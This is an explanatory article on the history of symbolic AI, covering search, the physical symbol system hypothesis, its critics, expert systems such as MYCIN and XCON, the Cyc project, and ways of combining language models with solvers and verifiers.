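# Classical Symbolic AI (Expert Systems, A* Search, SAT Solvers) and Its Combination with Language Models

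## What symbolic AI is and why it was expected to reach general intelligence

Symbolic artificial intelligence is the older of the two main traditions in AI research. Its programs store explicit, human-readable symbols, such as names and logical statements, and process them using rules, logic and search. Researchers wrote the first of these programs in the mid-1950s, and the approach dominated the field for about three decades. Many people now call it good old-fashioned AI, or GOFAI. The other tradition builds neural networks, which learn from examples and store what they learn as large arrays of numbers. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. A neurosymbolic system divides the work between a neural network and a symbolic program, though researchers disagree about which systems the term covers.

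The founders of symbolic AI expected it to produce general intelligence, meaning a machine that could handle the range of problems people handle, and some predicted when this would happen.

### Symbols, rules, logic and search

A symbol is a pattern that stands for something. In a program about families, the expression parent(Ana, Ben) can stand for the fact that Ana is a parent of Ben, and parent(Ben, Cleo) for the fact that Ben is a parent of Cleo. A rule produces new expressions from old ones. For example, if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. Applying this rule to the two facts produces grandparent(Ana, Cleo), a fact that nobody entered. The stored facts and rules make up the system's knowledge base, and the program that draws conclusions from them is its inference engine.

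Logic determines which steps of this kind are safe. Suppose that whenever an alarm is armed, its light is on. If the light is off, the alarm is not armed. If the light is on, the alarm may or may not be armed, because something else may have switched the light on. A method that takes only safe steps is sound, meaning it never returns a wrong result if its starting statements are true. A method is complete if it finds a result whenever one exists. A program can have one property without the other. For example, a program that never returns a result is sound but not complete.

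When no rule gives the answer directly, a program must search for it by trying sequences of steps. For example, suppose the task is to measure out four litres using a tap and two unmarked jugs, one of three litres and one of five. A program can write each situation as a pair of numbers, with the water in the small jug first, and start at (0, 0). The moves are to fill a jug, empty it, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. By trying moves and keeping a list of the situations it has already met, the program can reach (0, 5), (3, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 5) and finally (3, 4), with four litres in the large jug. Only 24 pairs of whole litres fit in the jugs, so this search finishes almost immediately.

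Most problems are far larger. If every situation offers 10 moves, there are 100 sequences of two moves and 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, of ten. A computer that examines a million sequences a second needs nearly three hours to examine them all. At twenty moves there are 10<sup>20</sup> sequences, and the same computer needs about three million years. A machine a thousand times faster gets only three moves further in the same time. In general, a tree with B branches at each point and depth D has B<sup>D</sup> endpoints, and researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion.

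The usual remedy is a heuristic, an estimate or rule of thumb for choosing which option to try first. Some heuristics also discard options. One that cuts ten moves to the three most promising at each step leaves 59,049 sequences at depth ten instead of ten billion. Discarding options makes the search incomplete, since the only solution may lie on a discarded branch.

Sometimes knowledge removes the need for search. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, illustrates this with school algebra. With numbers in place of the lecture's letters, the equation might be 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. A program could generate numbers and test each one. A better program compares the equation with the form a solution must have, X = something, and removes the differences one at a time. It subtracts 2X from both sides, subtracts 3, divides by 3, and arrives at X = 4, with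 only one option to consider at each step. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search a program does is not a measure of its intelligence, since long searches happen when a program lacks knowledge.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had been working on such programs for twenty years by then. In 1955, they and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in formal logic. Simon stressed that it discovered proofs and did not merely verify them, which a simple algorithm could do, and this distinction has remained important.

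The General Problem Solver, or GPS, followed in about 1957, and *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described it at the end of the next year. GPS separated the problem-solving method from the subject matter, so that one program could in principle work on any problem stated in the right form. Its central technique was means-ends analysis, which compares the present situation with the goal, finds a difference, and chooses an action that reduces it, as in the algebra example. This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* also lists backward chaining, which starts at the goal and works back to the step that must have come just before it, and splitting a goal into subgoals.

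Many of these mechanisms came from studying how people solve problems. Newell and Simon asked subjects to think aloud as they worked, then studied the transcripts. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) presented a psychological theory meant to predict how a person performs on a given task and explain which processes the person uses. The same kind of program was both an engineered system and a model of the mind, and its developers' confidence in each strengthened their confidence in the other.

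### The physical symbol system hypothesis

The lecture, published in 1976, stated the idea behind these programs in a general form. A physical symbol system contains symbols (physical patterns), expressions built from them, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Two further conditions, designation and interpretation, give the patterns their meaning. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if it designates a process the system can carry out, as a computer does with a line of code.

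The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence. They used "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. General intelligence meant the scope of human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

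A general-purpose computer with enough memory is a physical symbol system. If symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence, some program would make that computer generally intelligent, and the remaining work is to find it. If symbol systems are also necessary, human beings are symbol systems too, so studying human reasoning can supply the design. Necessity would also mean that no approach without symbols will succeed.

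The word "organised" is important because the hypothesis implies that a suitable program exists but gives no indication of how hard it is to find. Newell and Simon partly addressed this with a second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. They presented both hypotheses as empirical claims, like the germ theory of disease, that could turn out to be false.

Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was two decades of working programs, and their evidence for necessity was the success of symbolic models of human problem solving. They added that no rival theory was specific enough to test. The evidence for sufficiency was weaker than it looked, because programs that each do one task well do not show that a single program could do all of them well. Newell and Simon also conceded that few programs worked at a professional level. The best-known exceptions were Arthur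 Samuel's checkers program and DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds. Programs that had to see, hear or move about performed far below human level.

The argument from the absence of rivals no longer holds, because neural networks are a rival. Whether they refute the claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system depends on what counts as a symbol. If any pattern of bits counts, every program on a digital computer is a symbol system and the hypothesis is almost empty. If a symbol has to designate something, as Newell and Simon required, an array of learned numbers is not obviously a symbol.

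### Simon's predictions

Simon had set dates for this expectation long before the hypothesis had a name. He did so on 14 November 1957, in a talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He told the audience that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, though he warned that successful examples were still very few. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

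Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage and points out that the chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten, with IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997. The prediction about psychology fared best. In 1976 Newell and Simon reported that symbolic models dominated the study of problem solving and long-term memory, though they were assessing their own school and only part of psychology.

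The mathematician Richard Bellman soon complained to the journal. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, summarized his charges that they had been incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each one. Simon went further in the 1960s, writing that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* attributes the quotation to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to *The New Science of Management Decision*. Simon never recanted the four predictions of 1957. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an email exchange about the source of the chess prediction, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again, for the same reasons.

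### Dreyfus on skill and background understanding

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT, compared AI with alchemy in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper he wrote while at RAND that summer. He argued that analysing intelligent behaviour in a digital computer's terms leaves out three human abilities. The first is fringe consciousness, the dim awareness of something at the edge of attention, as when a chess player senses trouble on one side of the board before examining any move there. The second is telling what is essential in a situation from what is accidental. The third is tolerating ambiguity, as when context settles what a remark means without anyone listing all its possible meanings. Where people use these abilities, Dreyfus wrote, programs have to rely on heuristic search, trial and error, and exhaustive enumeration.

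In later work with his brother Stuart, Dreyfus framed his argument as a distinction between knowing that and knowing how. People recognise a face, drive to work or find the right thing to say without consulting rules. According to Dreyfus, this know-how depends on a background of bodily habit, culture and purpose that nobody stores as separate facts. If so, a program that has only explicit facts and rules will lack what expertise requires, however many more it is given.

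Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied at length and without much courtesy in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He singled out the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. His more serious charge was that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that none could. This was a fair objection to the reasoning, and Papert thought it applied repeatedly. Papert also arranged a chess game between Dreyfus and a program called Mac Hack, which Dreyfus lost. The loss did little to refute Dreyfus, since he had not said that a computer would never play chess.

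In their 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon accepted that chess masters search little, and that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches. They attributed this skill to recognition and estimated that a master has stored about 50,000 patterns, each with a suggestion of what to do. On this account, intuition is a very large memory, which a symbolic program could also have. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can write out the contents of that memory, as the Cyc project tried to do by hand for common sense.

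Dreyfus turned out to be about half right. Systems did eventually acquire much of this background knowledge, by learning from examples rather than from hand-written rules. But he had also written that progress in the hardest areas must await computers "of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype, whereas the neural networks that did the learning run on digital computers.

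### The Lighthill report

The objection that did the most immediate damage came from Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded British university research, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months reading the literature and corresponding with researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four other scientists.

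Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He condemned the work in between, which he called building robots and which included general problem solving. He argued that the main cause of disappointment was the combinatorial explosion. As a knowledge base grows, the number of ways to combine its elements grows explosively, so a general method that works on a toy problem fails on a real one. Heuristics limit this growth, but in his view they do so by using what people have already learned about the problem. The best chess programs played like good club amateurs. Their programmers had based the function that evaluated positions entirely on human knowledge, and the computer contributed speed. He therefore expected programs to succeed in narrow domains where someone had supplied a lot of detailed knowledge, while the general-purpose program seemed "as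 remote as ever".

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, answered both parts of this argument. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that it did not matter that humans supplied the heuristics, because how to express knowledge in a form that guides search was what the field studied. He called the claim that heuristics would fail on large knowledge bases "almost an act of faith". Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill but pointed to one general result about heuristics, the theorem of Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, which underlies the A* search algorithm.

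John McCarthy, who created the programming language LISP, replied separately in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He insisted that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning", and that a heuristic is by definition a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving, and that the inventors of GPS and of a later system, PLANNER, had published predictions based on formalisms that turned out not to be general enough.

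Despite their tone, the two sides agreed that no program had yet overcome the combinatorial explosion across many domains, and that the successful programs all contained a lot of knowledge about one domain. They disagreed about whether a program could ever find its own heuristics. Sutherland conceded that no solution to this problem was in sight, so his optimism also rested on faith.

The report made funders lose confidence in British AI for almost a decade. Researchers elsewhere built on DENDRAL's example and adopted what they came to call the knowledge principle, that a program's power comes mostly from what it contains about its subject. In chess, Newell and Simon had thought brute-force search was an increasingly unpromising way to play well, but Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with vastly more computing power than earlier programs had. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later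 cited the match as evidence for what he called the bitter lesson, that general methods that take advantage of computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge.

### Neural networks, language models and reasoning models

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus date the split between two opposed visions of the computer to the early 1950s. Symbolic AI was the attempt to make a mind, while neural networks descend from the attempt to model the brain, although their units only loosely resemble real nerve cells.

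A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. In training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody enters rules, and people can rarely identify a fact stored in a single weight.

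A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with most of the probability on "Paris". A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely through rewards for correct final answers, to write a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. The model can use these steps to try an approach, find a mistake and go back, much as the older search programs did.

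None of this guarantees a correct answer to any particular new question, even if the model is nearly always right. Training raises the average probability of good answers over the training examples, and no separate step checks each sentence the model produces against the facts or the rules of logic. A reasoning model generates its intermediate steps by the same process as its answer, so they can be wrong too, and the model may continue fluently from a wrong step. If each step of a hundred-step argument were right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole argument would be right only about 37% of the time. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real errors are not independent and reasoning models catch many of their own.

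The conclusions of a sound inference engine are guaranteed to be true if the statements it starts from are true and mean what the user intended. Somebody still has to supply those statements, and this labour held symbolic AI back.

### Four ways of joining the two

The strengths of each tradition offset the weaknesses of the other fairly well, which explains the interest in combining them. One way is to have the language model translate a problem into a formal statement for a solver, a program that searches systematically for a solution or a proof that none exists. Researchers call this translation formalisation. A model might turn "returns are accepted for a month" into the formula days ≤ 30, and the solver would then work out the consequences without error. The weak point is the translation. If the shop meant a calendar month, the solver's conclusions may be wrong even though its reasoning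 is correct.

In another arrangement, the model proposes an answer and a symbolic program, the verifier, checks it. This matches Newell and Simon's definition of a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of candidates, with the neural network as the generator and the verifier as the test. In mathematics, the verifier may be a proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A sound verifier rejects every wrong answer, but the system is not guaranteed to be complete, because the model may never propose a right one. Many questions also have no exact test.

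A program can also restrict what the model may output. Before the model generates each token, the program sets the probability of every token that a grammar or set of rules forbids to zero. A model restricted this way cannot produce a malformed date or a category that is not on the list, but it can still produce the wrong date in the correct format.

Finally, the model can write or improve the symbolic program itself, for instance by drafting a heuristic for a search algorithm or changing a solver's code. The finished program then runs without the model, using an ordinary amount of computation, and other programs can measure whether it is faster than the old one. Speed tests don't show whether it is still sound, and a careless change can break a solver that used to be correct. The heuristics now come from a machine, which Sutherland saw no way to achieve in 1972.

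## Expert systems: MYCIN and XCON

An expert system is a program that applies extensive knowledge of a narrow subject to problems that usually need a specialist. DENDRAL became the model for later ones. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, developed it at Stanford University with the biologist Joshua Lederberg. A chemist gave DENDRAL a compound's formula and readings from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and measures their mass. The program generated candidate structures, using chemists' knowledge to limit their number, and tested them against the readings. Its programmers wrote this knowledge directly into the code. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, consider that a practical choice, because the knowledge needed to interpret such readings changes little. Later systems stored their knowledge as separate rules, which people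 could read and change without rewriting the program.

### MYCIN's rules and questions

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. Newell called it the granddaddy of expert systems, although its own laboratory preferred to give that title to DENDRAL. Doctors often have to start treatment before lab tests identify the organism responsible, so MYCIN had to recommend drugs on incomplete evidence.

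Its knowledge base held several hundred if-then statements, which Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, call production rules. In plain English, one of them runs:

> If the infection is a primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere in the body), and the sample came from a site that is normally sterile, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

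Like the General Problem Solver, MYCIN worked by backward chaining from a goal. To identify an organism, MYCIN collects every rule that draws a conclusion about identity, including this one, and tries each in turn. The condition that the infection is a primary bacteremia becomes a new goal, so MYCIN looks for rules that draw conclusions about the type of infection. Those rules have conditions of their own. When MYCIN needs a fact that no rule can supply, such as where a sample came from, it asks the doctor. If the answer makes a condition false, MYCIN drops the rule without asking about its remaining conditions. A doctor could ask why a question mattered, and the program would display the rule it was working on.

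### Certainty factors

The 0.7 in the rule is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Doctors could also qualify their own answers. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a 1978 session whose opening instructions cover what to do when the user is unsure. If the least certain condition of the *Bacteroides* rule had a factor of 0.8, MYCIN would multiply 0.8 by 0.7 and give the conclusion a factor of 0.56.

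Often several rules support the same conclusion. If one gives it 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, MYCIN combines them by the formula

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1) = 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

The designers meant a positive factor to measure how much of the existing doubt the evidence removes. The 0.6 removes 60% of the doubt, and the 0.5 then removes half of the remaining 40%. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and no amount of supporting evidence pushes the total above 1.

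Critics objected that numbers combined in this way do not behave as probabilities should. If 10% of similar patients have a disease, the initial doubt is 90%. A finding with a factor of 0.6 removes 60% of that doubt and raises the probability to 64%. A finding with a factor of 0.5, taken alone, raises it to 55%. MYCIN's combined factor of 0.8 corresponds to 82%. If the two findings occur independently of each other, both among patients who have the disease and among those who do not, Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives 95%. But if every patient with the stronger finding also has the weaker one, the weaker one adds no information and the right answer is 64%. MYCIN's formula gives 82% in both cases because it uses only the two factors and does not account for how the findings are related.

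Certainty factors can also rank diagnoses in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of disease A from 50% to 60% and that of disease B from 10% to 37%. A's certainty factor is 0.2, because the evidence removes a fifth of the doubt about A, and B's is 0.3, because it removes three tenths of the doubt about B. B therefore ranks higher, although A is much more likely.

Certainty factors were attractive because doctors could supply them. A full probabilistic treatment of 20 yes-or-no findings involves more than a million combinations for each disease, and nobody had data on them. MYCIN could also tolerate some error in its factors, because it chose drugs to cover all the likely organisms, so a mistake about which was most likely would often have left the prescription unchanged. A program that has to give a single answer doesn't have this protection.

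### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a test published in 1979 that compared MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis with those of doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The treatment that the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

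Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions as acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of them scored 62.5%. The actual treatment scored 57.5%, the resident 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN, three of the five Stanford specialists and the treating doctors never failed to cover a treatable organism. The treating doctors achieved this by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once, often more than the patient needed.

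MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so the result is better evidence that MYCIN equalled the specialists than that it beat them. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, most endorsed MYCIN's choice of tuberculosis drugs, but two called it unacceptable. A person had already examined each patient and written down the relevant facts, so the test covered only the choice of drugs.

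No hospital used MYCIN routinely. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept it, whether it would improve care, what it would cost and what legal questions it would raise. There were also practical obstacles. MYCIN ran on a research computer with no connection to patients' records, so doctors had to enter each case by answering a long series of questions. It covered only a few kinds of infection. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) adds that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saved doctors little work. Yu and colleagues also credited part of MYCIN's performance to frequent updates from recent journals, and a hospital would have needed someone to continue them.

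### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The best-known commercial expert system, XCON, configured minicomputers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers chose from hundreds of components, and their orders often left out a necessary part or combined parts that would not work together. Staff called technical editors corrected the orders and drew assembly diagrams. DEC had tried and failed to automate this work with conventional programs. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how he began building a rule-based system for the job at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1978. He called it R1, and DEC renamed it XCON.

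XCON used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and adds to them until the job is finished. A customer's order went into a store called working memory. On each cycle, the program compared its rules with working memory, selected one whose conditions held, and carried out its action. This changed working memory, so different rules could apply on the next cycle. One rule had eight conditions, including that the program was placing circuit boards, that the next board was of a certain type, and that a suitable rack had enough free slots for it. Its action was to start checking whether there was also panel space. Forward chaining suits this task because the program has to build the answer piece by piece, rather than test a list of possible answers as in diagnosis.

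Given enough knowledge, XCON could pick a correct option at every step and never had to undo one. McDermott had expected it to propose arrangements, reject the bad ones and try again. An order took about 1,000 steps with an average of three options at each, which is too many combinations for blind search. XCON behaved like the program in Newell and Simon's algebra example, in which knowledge takes the place of search.

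In DEC's formal test, six experts checked XCON's output on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. But in regular use between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, though some of these came from errors in the order data or from the reporter's misunderstandings. By 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, XCON was configuring over 97% of orders for DEC's VAX-11 computers.

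DEC had to add rules continually to get there. The later figures in the table come from *R1 And Beyond*, an account by DEC employee Stephen Polit; from Bobrow and colleagues; and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Version that DEC tested | McDermott |
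| June 1980 | about 500 | After a complete rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | In use at all DEC's US assembly plants | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 computers made in the US | Polit |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | Also the more complicated PDP-11 family | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Replacement under development | Soloway and colleagues |

Only some of this growth came from new products. Bobrow and colleagues report that about half the rules DEC added to the original system refined its knowledge of the job it was already doing.

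DEC judged the effort worthwhile. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year, while Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* cites DEC's own claim of more than $40 million a year for XCON and a related system together. DEC may have exaggerated the success of its best-known project, but faster and more accurate configuration was clearly valuable because customers paid only once their machines worked.

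XCON took a lot of work to maintain. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, and Wright (1993) gives DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed annually. At first, rules made these changes easy because a programmer could add one without touching the others. But when two rules applied at once, XCON preferred the more specific one, so a new rule could stop an old one from running even though nobody had edited it. Bobrow and colleagues estimate that turning the prototype into the finished product took over 50 person-years. By 1987 DEC was rewriting the whole system in a new rule language, RIME, because XCON was getting harder to change.

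### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck and brittleness

Many in the field blamed the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts, a problem that arose before maintenance began and that researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a book on the project, uses the term knowledge engineering for transferring an expert's knowledge into a program. A knowledge engineer interviewed experts, wrote rules, ran them on test cases and took the mistakes back to the experts. Feigenbaum maintained that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional, in keeping with his knowledge principle.

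McDermott's experience was less encouraging. In the spring of 1979 he guessed that his prototype held half the knowledge it needed. Within five months the number of rules had tripled, and two thirds of them dealt with special situations. DEC's experts had sworn they had told him everything about two parts of the task, but they were wrong. They could say what was missing only when they saw XCON make a mistake, and their explanation then became a rule. This partly supports Dreyfus's claim that experts don't work from rules they could recite, but it also shows that such rules can be collected by having experts explain mistakes. The procedure was slow, and the next unusual order might expose another gap.

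Collecting expert knowledge was even harder when no single expert knew the whole subject. At Xerox, Bobrow and colleagues worked on Pride, a system to help engineers design the mechanisms that move paper through copiers. They found the knowledge scattered among specialists, some of whom could produce plausible designs but could not analyse whether the designs would work.

Gaps in the knowledge that experts supplied made these systems brittle, which Senator describes as giving unreliable results at or beyond the edge of a system's knowledge. A human specialist usually notices when a case is outside their field, but MYCIN had no means of doing so. Bobrow and colleagues call it a shallow system, because its rules linked symptoms to diseases and treatments with no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a drug cures the disease. In 1984, John McCarthy gave the example of a patient with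 cholera, for whom MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration first.

One remedy was to give programs the underlying theory of their subject. Some research systems had it, such as SOPHIE, which diagnosed faults in equipment and could reason from first principles about how a device worked. In 1986, Bobrow and colleagues judged such systems too slow for real applications because they took very small steps towards solving a large problem. Cyc, which began in the same decade, tried to supply the common sense that expert systems lacked.

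### The end of the boom

Companies invested anyway. Senator estimates that they spent around $1 billion on expert systems in 1985. When Time reported on the industry, IBM had 50 systems in use and the chemical company Du Pont had 200, with plans for 2,000 by 1990. Japan's government was funding the Fifth Generation project, an ambitious computing programme, and Feigenbaum urged the United States to respond with a similar effort. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative on the assumption that expert systems would be ready for large-scale military use once hardware improved.

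The following year Drew McDermott of Yale, a different McDermott from XCON's designer, warned a conference panel that inflated expectations could lead to what some people called an "AI Winter". In his worst case, the government programmes would collapse, the start-ups would fail and researchers would rename their projects to keep their grants. Much of this was happening by the end of the decade.

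The failure of the Lisp hardware business had little to do with whether expert systems worked. Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, and firms such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a far larger market, and these overtook Lisp machines at a much lower price. Lisp machines would probably have lost to them even if every expert system had been as useful as XCON. DARPA retreated partly because its projects had disappointed, but also because its budget was cut and its leaders chose to move the money to high-performance numerical computing.

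The software firms sold shells, which were inference engines with an empty knowledge base. They were modeled on EMYCIN, which was MYCIN with its medical rules removed. Senator explains that customers wanted systems already filled with knowledge of their own industry, because acquiring that knowledge was the main cost. A company that bought a shell still had most of the work to do and needed scarce, expensive specialists to do it. Communications of the ACM notes that by 1989 DEC, the showcase customer, had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, which few companies could afford. The article compares shells with relational databases, which also began as university and industrial research and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. But companies learned to run the databases themselves, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses.

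Another problem was that many expert systems stood alone, while the large firms that might have bought them ran their business through databases. According to Senator, an airline's reservations system has to keep track of a booking that several employees handle over several days, and an AI program is useful there only if it works closely with the reservations database.

Rule-based programs survived as components of ordinary software. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products. OPS5, the language of XCON, led to the commercial tool ART, which influenced CLIPS, a rule language that NASA developed in the mid-1980s and that programmers still use. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, the essential technology of expert systems was what the industry now calls a rules engine. Banks and insurers use these engines to decide, for instance, whether an applicant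 qualifies for a loan or whether a policy covers a claim.

These uses avoid much of what made MYCIN's task hard. A bank sets its own lending policy, so nobody has to extract it from an expert, and the bank can have the engine send any case the rules do not cover to a member of staff. Someone still has to keep the rules consistent when the policy changes. Some firms now write rules of the same kind to check the output of language models.

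## Cyc: writing down common sense by hand

Cyc was the most determined attempt to give a program the general knowledge that expert systems lacked. Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, started the project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, and led it until his death in 2023. He wanted a team to write down, in formal logic, facts that everyone knows but rarely states, such as that water flows downhill or that a person lives for one unbroken stretch of time. He expected the program to learn the rest by reading once it contained enough of these facts.

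Lenat knew Cyc was a long shot. Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* quotes a profile in which his early estimate was that the project would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with a 10–20% chance of success. In another profile, *Doug Lenat*, he put the chance of greatly changing how the world works at 2–10%, and thought that anyone offered those odds should take them.

### The threshold argument

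Lenat and Feigenbaum argued for the project in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) and published a longer version in 1991. They started from the knowledge principle, the idea that specific knowledge matters more than clever reasoning.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's best example was DENDRAL. For the formula C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>43</sub>N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814, chemists' heuristics for reading mass spectra cut it to 1,284,792, and further chemical principles cut it to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, a different kind of measurement, then left a single structure. Lenat and Feigenbaum credited the added knowledge, which was a little generous, since the last cut, proportionally the largest, also needed new measurements.

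They argued that the benefit of adding knowledge depends on how much a program already has. With too little, it cannot even represent the problem properly. After that, each added piece helps more than the one before, until the program performs like a typical practitioner, which in a narrow field may take only 50 to 1,000 rules. Further rules mostly cover rare cases.

Outside their specialty, people fall back on more general knowledge or on analogy. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit may think of the current as water and look for leaks, or try switching it off and on. Expert systems could do neither. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program deciding that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. Their breadth hypothesis was that programs need these fallbacks, and they admitted that they had less evidence for it than for the knowledge principle.

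The route to general intelligence also depended on a claim about learning. Lenat had previously written two programs that made discoveries on their own. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, and rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent heuristics. Both eventually ran out of interesting things to find. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that this happened because a program learns new things only by relating them to knowledge it already has, so one that starts with little learns slowly.

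They therefore proposed to write a large knowledge base by hand, slowly, until the program could add to it faster by reading. After catching up with human knowledge, the program would do its own research. They allowed about a decade each for the writing and the reading. Lenat described the reading phase as ordinary schooling, with carefully graded readings, thought-provoking questions and some help with the difficult parts.

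Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that people know under a million concepts, and gave three estimates that roughly agreed. An encyclopedia has 30,000 articles with perhaps 30 concepts in each, or 900,000 in total. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky assumed that people form four new memories an hour from birth to adulthood, or about 800,000. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the numbers of concepts per article and memories per hour were guesses. Lenat and Feigenbaum also estimated that a program would need only 20–50% of these concepts to communicate easily with people.

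### How Cyc is built

Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe the resulting system in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. Its framework is an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in the world and the relations between them. Horses are animals and animals are physical objects, so a statement about physical objects also covers horses. Recording separately that a moose is not a mouse, and likewise for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living things, would take on the order of a hundred million rules. Cyc's developers instead gave it the biologists' classification of species and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

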